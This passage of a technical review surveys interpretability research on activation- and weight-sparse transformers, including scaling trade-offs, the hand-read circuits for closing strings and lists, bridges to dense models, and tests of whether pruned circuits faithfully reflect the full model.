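L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For the main model, 32^−0.038 is about 0.877 and 8^−0.015 is about 0.969, which gives a predicted loss of 1.44, compared with a measured loss of 1.466.

The formula also gives a price for sparsity. Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel that increase, the width has to grow by a factor *r* for which r^0.038 = 8^0.015, so

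r = 8^(0.015 / 0.038) ≈ 2.3

A model can therefore fire an eighth as many neurons and keep the same loss if it has 2.3 times as many in total. This factor ranges from 1.9 to 3.0 across the published intervals for the two exponents. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a possible route to large interpretable models.

That figure compares one sparse model with another. The penalty for sparsity is larger when the comparison is with a dense model, because the sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the 1,024 in the dense model with the same loss. The fit is also imprecise for so small an effect. It predicts that the loss will rise by 0.044 when K falls from 64 to 8, but its error on the main model is 0.025, more than half of that rise.

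A fit to one small dataset also can't show how much sparsity would hurt a large model's performance. Every model in the fit has five layers and a 256-dimensional stream, so the formula has no term for depth or for the size of the rest of the network. And if legal or scientific text needs many more features at once than a children's story does, a limit of eight neurons could hurt performance far more on that text.

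The shape of the formula is another reason for caution. It predicts that the loss will fall towards zero as the width grows, but some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable for any model. *Q-Sparse* (2024) fits sparsely activated language models with a formula that allows for this:

L(N, S) = E + A(S) / N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, S is the sparsity and E is a floor for all models. A(S) rises steeply as sparsity approaches 100%. Because the sparsity term is divided by a power of N, the gap between a sparse model and a dense one shrinks as both grow. Two formulas can give similar results over a narrow range of small models and very different results for large ones.

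Experiments beyond TinyStories give mixed results. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, keeping only the 64 largest values of the residual stream after every layer but the last two. If their layers have the usual proportions, the models range from about 170 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The cost, measured in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), grew with depth:

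| Layers | Increase in perplexity, 1,024-dimensional stream | Increase in perplexity, 2,048-dimensional stream |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 16 | 20% | 19% |
| 24 | 27% | 25% |

The largest model's accuracy on an easy set of multiple-choice science questions fell from 64% to 33%, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest. Their limit applies to the residual stream, which feeds into every later layer, so it may do more damage than a limit on MLP neurons.

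*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) is more encouraging. It penalises activity inside the MLP blocks partway through training, in models of five sizes. The loss barely rose when more than 90% of the activations were zero, and the larger models became sparser under the same penalty. But a model with 90% sparsity still uses a tenth of its neurons on each token, which is 100 times the share that fires in the Sparse Transformer.

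### Packing sparse neurons into a dense block

The Sparse Transformer can also be used to watch polysemantic neurons form. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP block with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of the 8,192-neuron MLP block in the model's middle layer. In this kind of training, called distillation, the original block is the teacher and the new one is the student. The student had no limit on how many neurons could fire, and it reproduced about 92% of the variation in the teacher's output.

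They then measured each student neuron's average activity when a given teacher neuron fired. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of that activity. Each student neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons. These figures are consistent, because if each of the 8,192 teacher neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron is used by an average of 160 teacher neurons.

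One student neuron illustrates the mixing. Of its four strongest teacher neurons, one fires on "own" and promotes body parts, one fires on "they" and promotes verbs, one fires on "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and one fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. Each of the four is simple, but a person who saw only the student neuron would have trouble saying what it does.

The figure of 150 probably includes some coincidence. Up to eight teacher neurons fire on the same token, and the measure credits a student neuron's activity to all of them, even those unrelated to it. This also affects the paper's finding that teacher neurons which often fire together end up in the same student neurons, because two teacher neurons that always fired together would get identical scores whatever the student had learned.

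The weights are better evidence, since they don't depend on which neurons fire together. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher neurons' weight vectors, counting the most closely associated neurons more heavily, and compared the result with the student neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, versus 0.15 when they shuffled the pairings. So a polysemantic neuron in the student is, to a fair extent, a blend of the sparse neurons it replaced.

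The theory of superposition predicts this for a network with too few neurons, and here the features come from training on text instead of from an experimenter's design. But the teacher was already readable, so the experiment shows that compression can make readable neurons unreadable. It doesn't show that every unreadable neuron in an ordinary model is a mixture of readable parts.

### Sparse training and sparse models

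In the Sparse Transformer, the limit applies both during training and afterwards, so it's unclear which matters. Ferrao and colleagues' self-ablating models apply it only during training. Extra gating weights choose the *k* most relevant neurons and attention units. The model makes one prediction with only these active and another with everything active, and training reduces the sum of the two losses. After training, the researchers remove the gates, which leaves an ordinary TinyStories model with three million parameters and no limit on how many neurons fire.

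The resulting neurons were slightly easier to describe and more selective. In the last four layers, they responded to between three and six types of token, compared with seven or eight without the training method. The circuits were also smaller. For a task in which the model must work out who receives something, an automated search kept 79 connections in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablating ones. A stricter limit didn't reliably give a smaller circuit. In one version of the method, the circuit had 36 connections at *k* = 8, 30 at *k* = 4, 54 at *k* = 2 and 36 at *k* = 1. Perplexity rose by between 13% and 22%.

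Ferrao and colleagues also report that overall sparsity fell while interpretability rose, which they found surprising. They measured sparsity with the L1 norm, a sum of absolute values, which rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The paper describes it as a sum over activations in one place and over weights in another, but neither sum counts zeros. For example, doubling every weight in a model would double the norm without changing how many weights are zero. So the increase doesn't show that more neurons fire or that more connections are in use. The experiment does suggest that training with few active neurons can make neurons somewhat more specialised, even if the finished model has no such limit.

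Many large models already use a form of activation sparsity for efficiency. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured how well one neuron or a few could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, in 12 models. Single neurons detected concepts better in the mixture-of-experts models than in the dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, about one billion of them active on each token, beat a dense model of the same size from the same family. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time.

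Part of that advantage may come from the search method. The search took the best result from any expert in any layer, and a model with many experts offers more candidates. It also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and selects eight in each of several parallel channels. The output of a channel is

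Σ gᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · z)

where z is the input, kᵢ and vᵢ are a selected neuron's input and output weights, and gᵢ is its score. Unlike an ordinary neuron, each of these is linear, with no ReLU or similar function. The selection step supplies all the nonlinearity the block needs. In a test with models of 1.2 billion parameters, adding a ReLU to the neurons made perplexity worse, raising it from 18.2 to 21.1.

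Schug compared models of up to four billion parameters trained with equal computation, and the new layer improved perplexity at every level of computation. This weakens the assumption that sparsity must hurt performance. But models trained with equal computation can differ in size, and the largest of these use less than 0.1% of their MLP parameters on any token but must store all of them. Schug also notes that savings in computation don't translate directly into shorter training times on current hardware.

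There is much less evidence on readability. It comes from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories and concerns combinations of neurons. Schug treats the set of neurons selected for a token, with their scores, as the unit to interpret, and looks for other tokens with similar sets. For "dog", the closest matches include "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". For "wore", the closest matches have no obvious connection. Schug also took sentences such as "The turtle was" and swapped in the set that the model had selected for a different noun. This moved the prediction only moderately towards the adjective that goes with the other noun.

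Schug did not score individual neurons, but some may be hard to read because, without a ReLU, a selected neuron's output can be positive or negative. The same neuron may therefore promote a word in one sentence and suppress it in another. So a model can be extremely sparse, and efficient as a result, even if the smallest part a person can interpret is a group of neurons.

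## What does a model learn when most of its weights are zero?

Even when few neurons can fire at once, each can still read from and write to the whole residual stream. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained language models with nearly all weights at zero on Python code, then looked for circuits small enough for a person to follow from input to output.

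### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, to generate 35 billion tokens of Python. Ten billion of those tokens are simple and repetitive, an idea they took from TinyStories, and the rest are closer to ordinary code. They hoped the simple code would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they didn't test whether it did. As with the story models, some of the readability may come from the training text.

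The models follow GPT-2's design, and most have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. In the main scaling experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the total parameter count from roughly 10 million to one billion, but allowed only 0.9 million to 14.8 million parameters to be nonzero.

The team trained the models with AdamW, a common optimizer. After each step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The next step still computed an update for every weight, including the zeros, so a zeroed weight could return if its update made it large enough to be kept. The models started dense and lost connections gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in these models has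 a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in a dense model.

The team also limited activations, keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network and setting the rest to zero. This is a mild limit compared with the Sparse Transformer, in which about 0.1% of neurons fire. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse. The team also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron so that fewer neurons would die. Gao and colleagues suspect that this keeps some useless neurons alive, which could make a random sample look less readable than it should.

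The model kept one dense part, a table that adds a fixed score to each possible next token depending on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, which is more than the total number of nonzero weights allowed in the smaller settings. Its meaning is still obvious, because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens.

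Zeros in the weight matrices also give the residual stream a privileged basis. If the stream were rotated, compensating for the rotation would fill the matrices with nonzero numbers, which the training rule forbids. Single coordinates of the stream, called channels in the paper, can therefore have their own meanings. Many of the readable units in the circuits are channels rather than neurons.

### Cutting a model down to one task

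Gao and colleagues looked for circuits using 20 tasks they wrote, in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it must close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it must decide from a file's name whether the program is opening the file to read or to write. In a third, it must choose what follows a variable's name based on whether the variable holds a string or a set.

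They then deleted as much of the model as each task allowed. In their circuits, a node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel at a point where a block reads or writes it. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

Each node *i* gets an adjustable number τᵢ, which works as a switch:

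- if τᵢ > 0, the node keeps its activation;
- otherwise, its activation is always its average over the training text.

The setting is the same for every token and every prompt. An optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets the price of a node. A switch has no slope for the optimiser to follow, so the team substituted the slope of a smooth curve when computing updates. The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15, or about 86%, for the right answer.

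Replacing a node's activation with its average over general text gives larger but more complete circuits than a common alternative, which uses the node's value on the paired prompt with the other answer. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the alternative would leave the name intact everywhere, and the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Averages over general text remove the name too.

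To find the circuit for each pair of model and task, the team ran 256 rounds of pruning with different settings. They then rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores to fit the task, though they say it's unclear whether this step is justified in general.

Gao and colleagues applied the same procedure to a sparse model and a dense model with about the same loss on the training text. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges at each task loss they targeted. Part of this difference comes from counting edges rather than nodes. If ten neurons read from the same ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges there, but a model with one weight in ten nonzero has about 10, even if both circuits contain the same nodes. A person still has about 90 fewer connections to explain in the sparse circuit, but the difference in edges doesn't show that the sparse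 model needs 16 times fewer nodes.

The circuits were sufficient, because the model could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. They were also necessary in the sense that fixing only the circuit's nodes at their averages severely damaged performance. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on stories and mostly found the smaller circuits again, but he also found evidence that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the original model.

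### The circuit that closes a string

The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The clearest one closes strings. A Python string must end with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it, so the model must retain the type of the opening quote until the string ends.

This requires an attention head. At each position, a head computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key from each earlier token. It then copies a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. When the query *q* and keys *k* are single numbers, as they are here, the weight on token *j* is

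exp(q kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q kᵢ)

leaving out a constant scale. The circuit works as follows.

1. The vector for the opening token marks a double quote in one residual channel and a single quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these signals and write the result to two further channels. One of these is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
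3. A head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote-type classifier as its value. Its query at the final token is a positive constant, so it attends to whichever earlier token has a large key, which is the opening quote.
4. The head writes the quote type into a channel at the final token, and that channel makes the matching closing quote more likely.

The third step works over long distances because of the exponential. If *qk* is 6 at the quote and 0 at 19 other tokens, the quote gets about 95% of the attention, and the text inside the string barely affects what the head copies.

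The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The MLP block has six nodes and six edges. Its nodes are the two channels it reads, two neurons and the two channels it writes. The attention head accounts for the other six nodes and three edges. Its nodes are the two channels the MLP writes, which are counted again because the head reads them, plus a query, a key, a value and one output channel. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes circuits of this size as simple enough to draw on a whiteboard.

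Gao and colleagues checked some of the description against ordinary code. Forcing the query to be constant everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output, so the simplification loses about 18% of what the output contributes. Across the training text, the channel that holds the answer is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this channel as a particularly clean example, and say that other nodes in the circuit are not always monosemantic.

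The four main components (the two neurons, the query–key pair and the value) have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The circuit explains what these components do when a string needs closing, but the other 32 edges presumably matter for something else, so the components may have other roles too.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

A good explanation should also predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody used to find the explanation. The team could test this on the circuit for closing lists. The model has to output one closing bracket for a flat list, such as a row of numbers, and two for a list inside another list.

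To do this, the model first marks every opening bracket. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens and computes the average of these marks. The result serves as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then turns that measure into a yes-or-no answer. Its softmax includes a large constant *s*, called an attention sink, which absorbs attention when no token matches well. For a single relevant token, the head's attention is

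1 / (1 + exp(s − qk))

where the query *q* is the measured depth. Attention stays near zero while *qk* is well below *s* and rises quickly to one once it is well above. The head then promotes the double bracket.

Counting brackets by averaging is unreliable because the result depends on the number of tokens. If each opening bracket adds 1 to the total, then *b* opening brackets among *n* tokens give an estimated depth of *b*/*n*. Two brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. An unmatched opening bracket earlier in the file should make it misclassify a flat list as nested.

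Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. A stray bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice. With nested lists of up to about 70 elements, the unpruned model became less likely to give the right answer as the list grew and the activation of the channel that stores the depth fell. A person reading the circuit could therefore find a bug that the 20 tasks had not revealed.

A later version of the paper adds that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. This shows that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training, and that studying a sparse model can suggest where to look for faults in a dense one. The shared failure is weaker evidence that both kinds of model count brackets by averaging, since a dense model could fail for another reason. For example, long nested lists may be rare in the training code.

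This circuit is also less fully explained than the string circuit. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. In one check, they replaced an attention block's contribution to the depth channel with a linear function of an earlier block's contribution. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for removing it entirely, so the two blocks do mostly the same thing in that channel.

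The last of the three circuits tracks the type of a variable called "current". One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable as a string or a set. When the name appears again, a later head attends to that copy and copies the type to the new position. The researchers say only that they believe the model works this way.

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Edges linking them to the rest of the model | Could one find the circuit without examples of the task? |
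|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 2 neurons, 1 query–key pair, 1 value | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Close a list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Probably difficult |
| Track a variable's type | 4 query–key pairs, 3 values | 100 | May be difficult |

The last column matters because the aim is to read a whole model, and nobody has a list of every task a model can do. For the list circuit, a reader without examples would have hundreds of connections to consider and no way to know which ones work together.

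The circuits also cover only the parts of the model that the 20 tasks use. Gao and colleagues looked at a few random nodes and found them "somewhat interpretable". They didn't rate random neurons blind or compute AutoInterp scores, so we can't compare their neurons directly with those of the Sparse Transformer. The evidence that individual weights are readable comes from the separate study of single parameters.

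### What happens as the models grow

The scaling result is about a trade-off between capability and readability. Gao and colleagues measured capability by the loss on the training text, and used the average number of edges in the circuits for the 20 tasks as a stand-in for readability.

- With the total number of parameters fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable.
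- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a larger total improved both.
- Widening the models, with the number of layers unchanged, therefore gave a better trade-off: smaller circuits at the same loss, or a lower loss with circuits of the same size.

Width helps because training has more places to put each connection. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each tenfold increase in the total number of weights adds about log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits to the choice of position for each nonzero weight. Width also spreads the connections over more neurons and channels, so each neuron or channel has fewer.

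In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues write that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable "remains a challenge". The abstract still contained that sentence when they presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The published trend therefore supports wider sparse models within the range they tested, but gives no grounds for extrapolating to a model with billions of nonzero weights.

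Besides circuit size, another reasonable measure of readability is how simple each node is to explain. The team tested this by replacing each node in a circuit with a switch between two values. If the circuit still works, a person needs to explain only when each node is on, not how strongly it fires. The results were noisy, but allowing more nonzero weights generally made this replacement work better while making the circuits larger, so a developer who wants readable models has to choose between simpler nodes and smaller circuits. Longer training lowered the loss but also usually produced larger circuits.

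The sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Skipping the zeros would mean fewer multiplications, but the fast parts of a modern AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these parts carry out about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose parts that can handle scattered numbers carry out about 60 trillion. If the zeros are left in place, a model with a billion weights takes as much computation to run as any other billion-parameter model, even if only a million of its weights are nonzero.

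Special software can skip the zeros, which Gao and colleagues found speeds up computation when fewer than about 1% of weights are nonzero. Training is harder to speed up because the method needs an update for every weight to decide which ones to keep nonzero at each step, and the optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They hope to train a readable model about as capable as GPT-3.

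### Bridges to a dense model

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention block and each MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into activations for the sparse model, and a decoder, which converts them back.

The training adds three requirements to ordinary next-token prediction. The encoders and decoders must accurately predict one model's activations from the other's. The final prediction must match the dense model's own when a computation starts in the dense model and crosses a bridge into the sparse one, and also when it crosses in the other direction. Ideally the two models' layers would be interchangeable in any combination, but the training covers only computations that cross once.

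If this works, a change to one readable channel in the sparse model should correspond to a meaningful change in the dense model. Suppose that the channel has activation *c* on the actual prompt and *c′* on a prompt with the other answer. The team added

s (c′ − c) d

to the dense model's activations, where *d* is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and *s* is a strength between 0 and 1.

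They ran two such steering tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they moved the quote-type channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. The second test used a channel that responds to lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which must end in a colon. The prompt ended with "return True", which should be followed by a new line. When they moved the channel towards its value for "while True", the dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

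Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The two tests used one small dense model, two hand-picked channels and a separately trained sparse model for each task. They show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that has roughly the expected effect. But a direction that simply means "a single quote comes next" would also pass the first test, so the tests can't establish that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse one.

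As further evidence that sparse and dense models are alike, the team reports that largely the same tokens are hard for both to predict. The correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. However, some tokens are hard for any model, such as the first letters of an arbitrary variable name, so this would probably be true even if sparse and dense models worked quite differently.

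Even with bridges, someone still has to train the sparse model. The researchers suggest reducing the computation this takes by training it only on a narrow set of important texts, such as ones that involve deception or refusals.

### Later work on larger and denser models

A year after the paper appeared, no one seems to have overcome the limit on size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the limitations of weight-sparse training.

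Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same method to train sparse models with more nonzero weights, but at much lower sparsity. Their models had eight layers and about 416 million parameters. Depending on the model, between 25% and 90% of the weights were zero, so even the sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights. The training data consisted of nine kinds of short logical proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

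With 75% of the weights at zero, the models still did well on the simplest version of this data, but they lost accuracy when Sheng and Fu varied the format of the proofs. When the two researchers compared groups of connections, the circuits in that sparse model overlapped little with those in a dense model, sometimes close to chance. The overlap in attention heads looked much higher, but fell sharply once the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random. The low overlap means that one can't simply look up a sparse model's circuit in a dense model. It doesn't refute the idea behind bridges, because two models can do the same computation with different parts.

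Other researchers start from a finished dense model, which avoids the cost of training a sparse one from scratch. The closest to weight-sparse training is a method from Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Replacing W with the product AB inserts a set of intermediate units into a single step. Each unit reads from a few inputs, given by a column of A, and writes to a few outputs, given by a row of B. The method fits A and B so that AB gives nearly the same results as W on a sample of real activations.

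Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the 12 layers of GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters) in this way. The small errors added up, giving a loss of 3.90. After they adjusted the nonzero values, the loss fell to 3.44. A model that they trained from scratch with weight sparsity and the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, had a loss of 3.45. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the other model.

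The comparison doesn't count the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, though anyone studying an existing model doesn't need to repeat that training. The sparse model was also a weak baseline. It had no activation sparsity, it was trained on less than a tenth as much text as Gao and colleagues' full dataset contains, and on two of the four tasks, removing its circuits had almost no effect on performance or even improved it. About two thirds of the weights were zero in both models, far fewer than 999 in 1,000.

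Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix. The method needed fewer connections per circuit than competing methods, which suggests that the factorisation itself works at that scale. It is less clear that the units are readable. In GPT-2 small, they examined six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit is monosemantic.

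Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made a different part of the model sparse. They added a gate to each link between two tokens in an attention head, then trained existing models to close as many gates as possible without exceeding a set loss. GPT-2 (124 million parameters) kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose by about 0.02. OLMo-7B (seven billion) kept 0.44%, and its loss rose by about 0.04. Circuits in the resulting models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. This is the best evidence so far that a model with billions of parameters can become much sparser with little increase in loss, but the method limits only which tokens exchange information, not the connections of the MLP neurons.

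Researchers can also simplify a model for one behaviour at a time. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains a small add-on to restore the original output, keeping a cut only if accuracy on the task and performance on other text stay within 5%. In eight models of up to four billion parameters, the circuits for four behaviours were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best method that doesn't change the weights. For sentences in which the model must identify who receives something, the circuit had 24 attention heads, compared with 61. However, the connections run between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so all 3,072 neurons in each GPT-2 small MLP block count as one component.

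## Do the readable parts show what the model really computes?

Pruning selects circuits that are small and perform the task well, but it doesn't check whether they use their nodes the way the full model does. Even a readable circuit can therefore work differently from the model it came from.

Drori tested how much this matters in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained three weight-sparse models and one dense model, all with two layers, on two billion tokens of SimpleStories. The sparse models have between 0.5 million and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and the dense one has 1.4 million. He then pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the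 same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

Drori then replaced the first task with a nonsensical one. After a prompt with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods,", the right answer was now "is", and after one with a female name it was "when". A model trained on stories has no reason to compute this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 95% for the "right" word. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is still small. A small circuit with low loss therefore doesn't show that the model was already doing the computation.

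Some nodes also mean something different in the circuit than in the full model. In one circuit for the punctuation task, a node is negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences, so it looks like a question detector. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head that attends to the name in the full model attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its only remaining value nodes respond almost exclusively to names, but it doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

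The clearest failure comes from the task with two people. Drori pruned the models using only prompts in which the two people have different genders, so two rules give the right answer:

| Prompt | Rule 1: match the first person | Rule 2: take the opposite of the second person |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | her |

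In the second prompt, both people are male, and only the first rule works. The full model, which has 1.3 million nonzero weights, was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it must rely mainly on the first rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which means they used the second rule.

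The full model may use the second rule a little, which would explain the drop from 89% to 81%. If the rules' effects add in log-odds, their sum is ln(0.89/0.11), or 2.09, and their difference is ln(0.81/0.19), or 1.45. The first rule then contributes about 1.77 and the second about 0.32. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages are averages over many prompts. If it is right, pruning often removed the main pathway and kept one with less than a fifth of its influence.

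### How normalisation flatters a small circuit

Layer normalisation is part of the explanation. Just before the model makes its prediction, this step divides the residual stream by its overall size, which pruning reduces.

Suppose the stream in the full model has length 10, with 2 units in the direction that favours "him". Dividing by the length gives a push towards "him" of 0.2. A pruned circuit keeps only 0.4 units of the original 2, but removing everything else has cut the stream's length to 1. Its push after the division is therefore 0.4, twice the full model's, even though it has only a fifth of the original signal.

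Drori tested this by making the pruned model divide by the sizes recorded in the full model. In the example, the push would then be 0.04, and the circuit would need many more nodes to reach the same loss. The real circuits became much larger. They did better on prompts with matching genders in the model with 1.3 million nonzero weights, but worse in the model with 0.5 million, which surprised him. He had tuned the pruning settings separately for each case, so luck may account for some of the difference.

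### Replies and stricter tests

Drori's results show a flaw in the pruning method, but he says they provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is a promising approach. His choice to set removed nodes to zero may also have exaggerated the problem, since Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but he later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the simplest pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had warned in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that their ablation test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They think full confidence will require a form of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the output stays the same.

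A researcher who works on decomposing models' weights replied to Drori's post that removing many nodes at once can hide their effects, because the effects can cancel. Suppose a circuit keeps one node, which adds 1 to the score for "her", and removes two others: node A, which adds 4, and node B, which subtracts 4. Removing A and B together changes nothing, so they look irrelevant. But restoring B without A lowers the score to −3, and the model changes its answer. The researcher proposed a different test, which restores subsets of the removed nodes, chosen either at random or by an optimiser that looks for the most damaging subset. A circuit passes only if it keeps working. The researcher suspected that recent work on neuron circuits, of which Arora and colleagues' is an example, might have the same weakness, but hadn't checked.

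Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran this test on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A typical token needs about 205 of them. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

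After the usual pruning, six parts were enough to produce "her", and its probability rose to 0.895. Four of them carry to the next position the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six parts also work for "The lady lost her crown". But when an optimiser restored the most damaging combination of the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer, but they don't include whatever stops the rest of the model from producing a different one.

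Testing random subsets was not strict enough in this case. A circuit of 14 parts had survived random restoration, but its probability of "her" also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case. When the pruning included worst-case subsets, the circuit grew to 150 parts, and the probability could still fall to 0.443.

A second prompt requires the model to close an angle bracket. Removing one attention layer's outputs at the final position from the full model cuts the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When everything outside the pruned circuit is already removed, also removing the circuit's parts in that layer leaves the probability close to 1. Someone using the usual test, which looks only at the circuit, would wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

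The stricter test can also reject a correct explanation. In a large enough collection of unrelated parts, an optimiser can find a combination whose small stray effects add up and make the explanation fail. Bushnaq and colleagues have no complete solution, but they suggest requiring an explanation to survive only the ablations a researcher would realistically make. Their own decomposition holds up moderately well against 20 steps of optimisation but collapses by 160.

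The reverse test, applied to the full model, is a more modest check. Sheng and Fu found components that appeared in a sparse model's circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in its circuits for the single rules. Removing these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved it on the single-rule ones. This is good evidence that the components help combine rules, though it doesn't show how.

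### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight, leave the rest of the model running normally, and check where in ordinary text the removal makes a difference. They don't prune the model or need to choose a task first.

For each weight, a language model sees the passages where the predictions change most and writes up to 100 short rules, in the form of Python functions, for when the weight matters. One rule, for example, is that the current word is "import" or "from". To test a rule *f*, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds. Then

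recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that keeping the weight only where the rule holds preserves all of the weight's benefit to the model. The inverse score is the same calculation with the weight present only where the rule does *not* hold, so it should be close to 0. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and its inverse score is at most 0.25.

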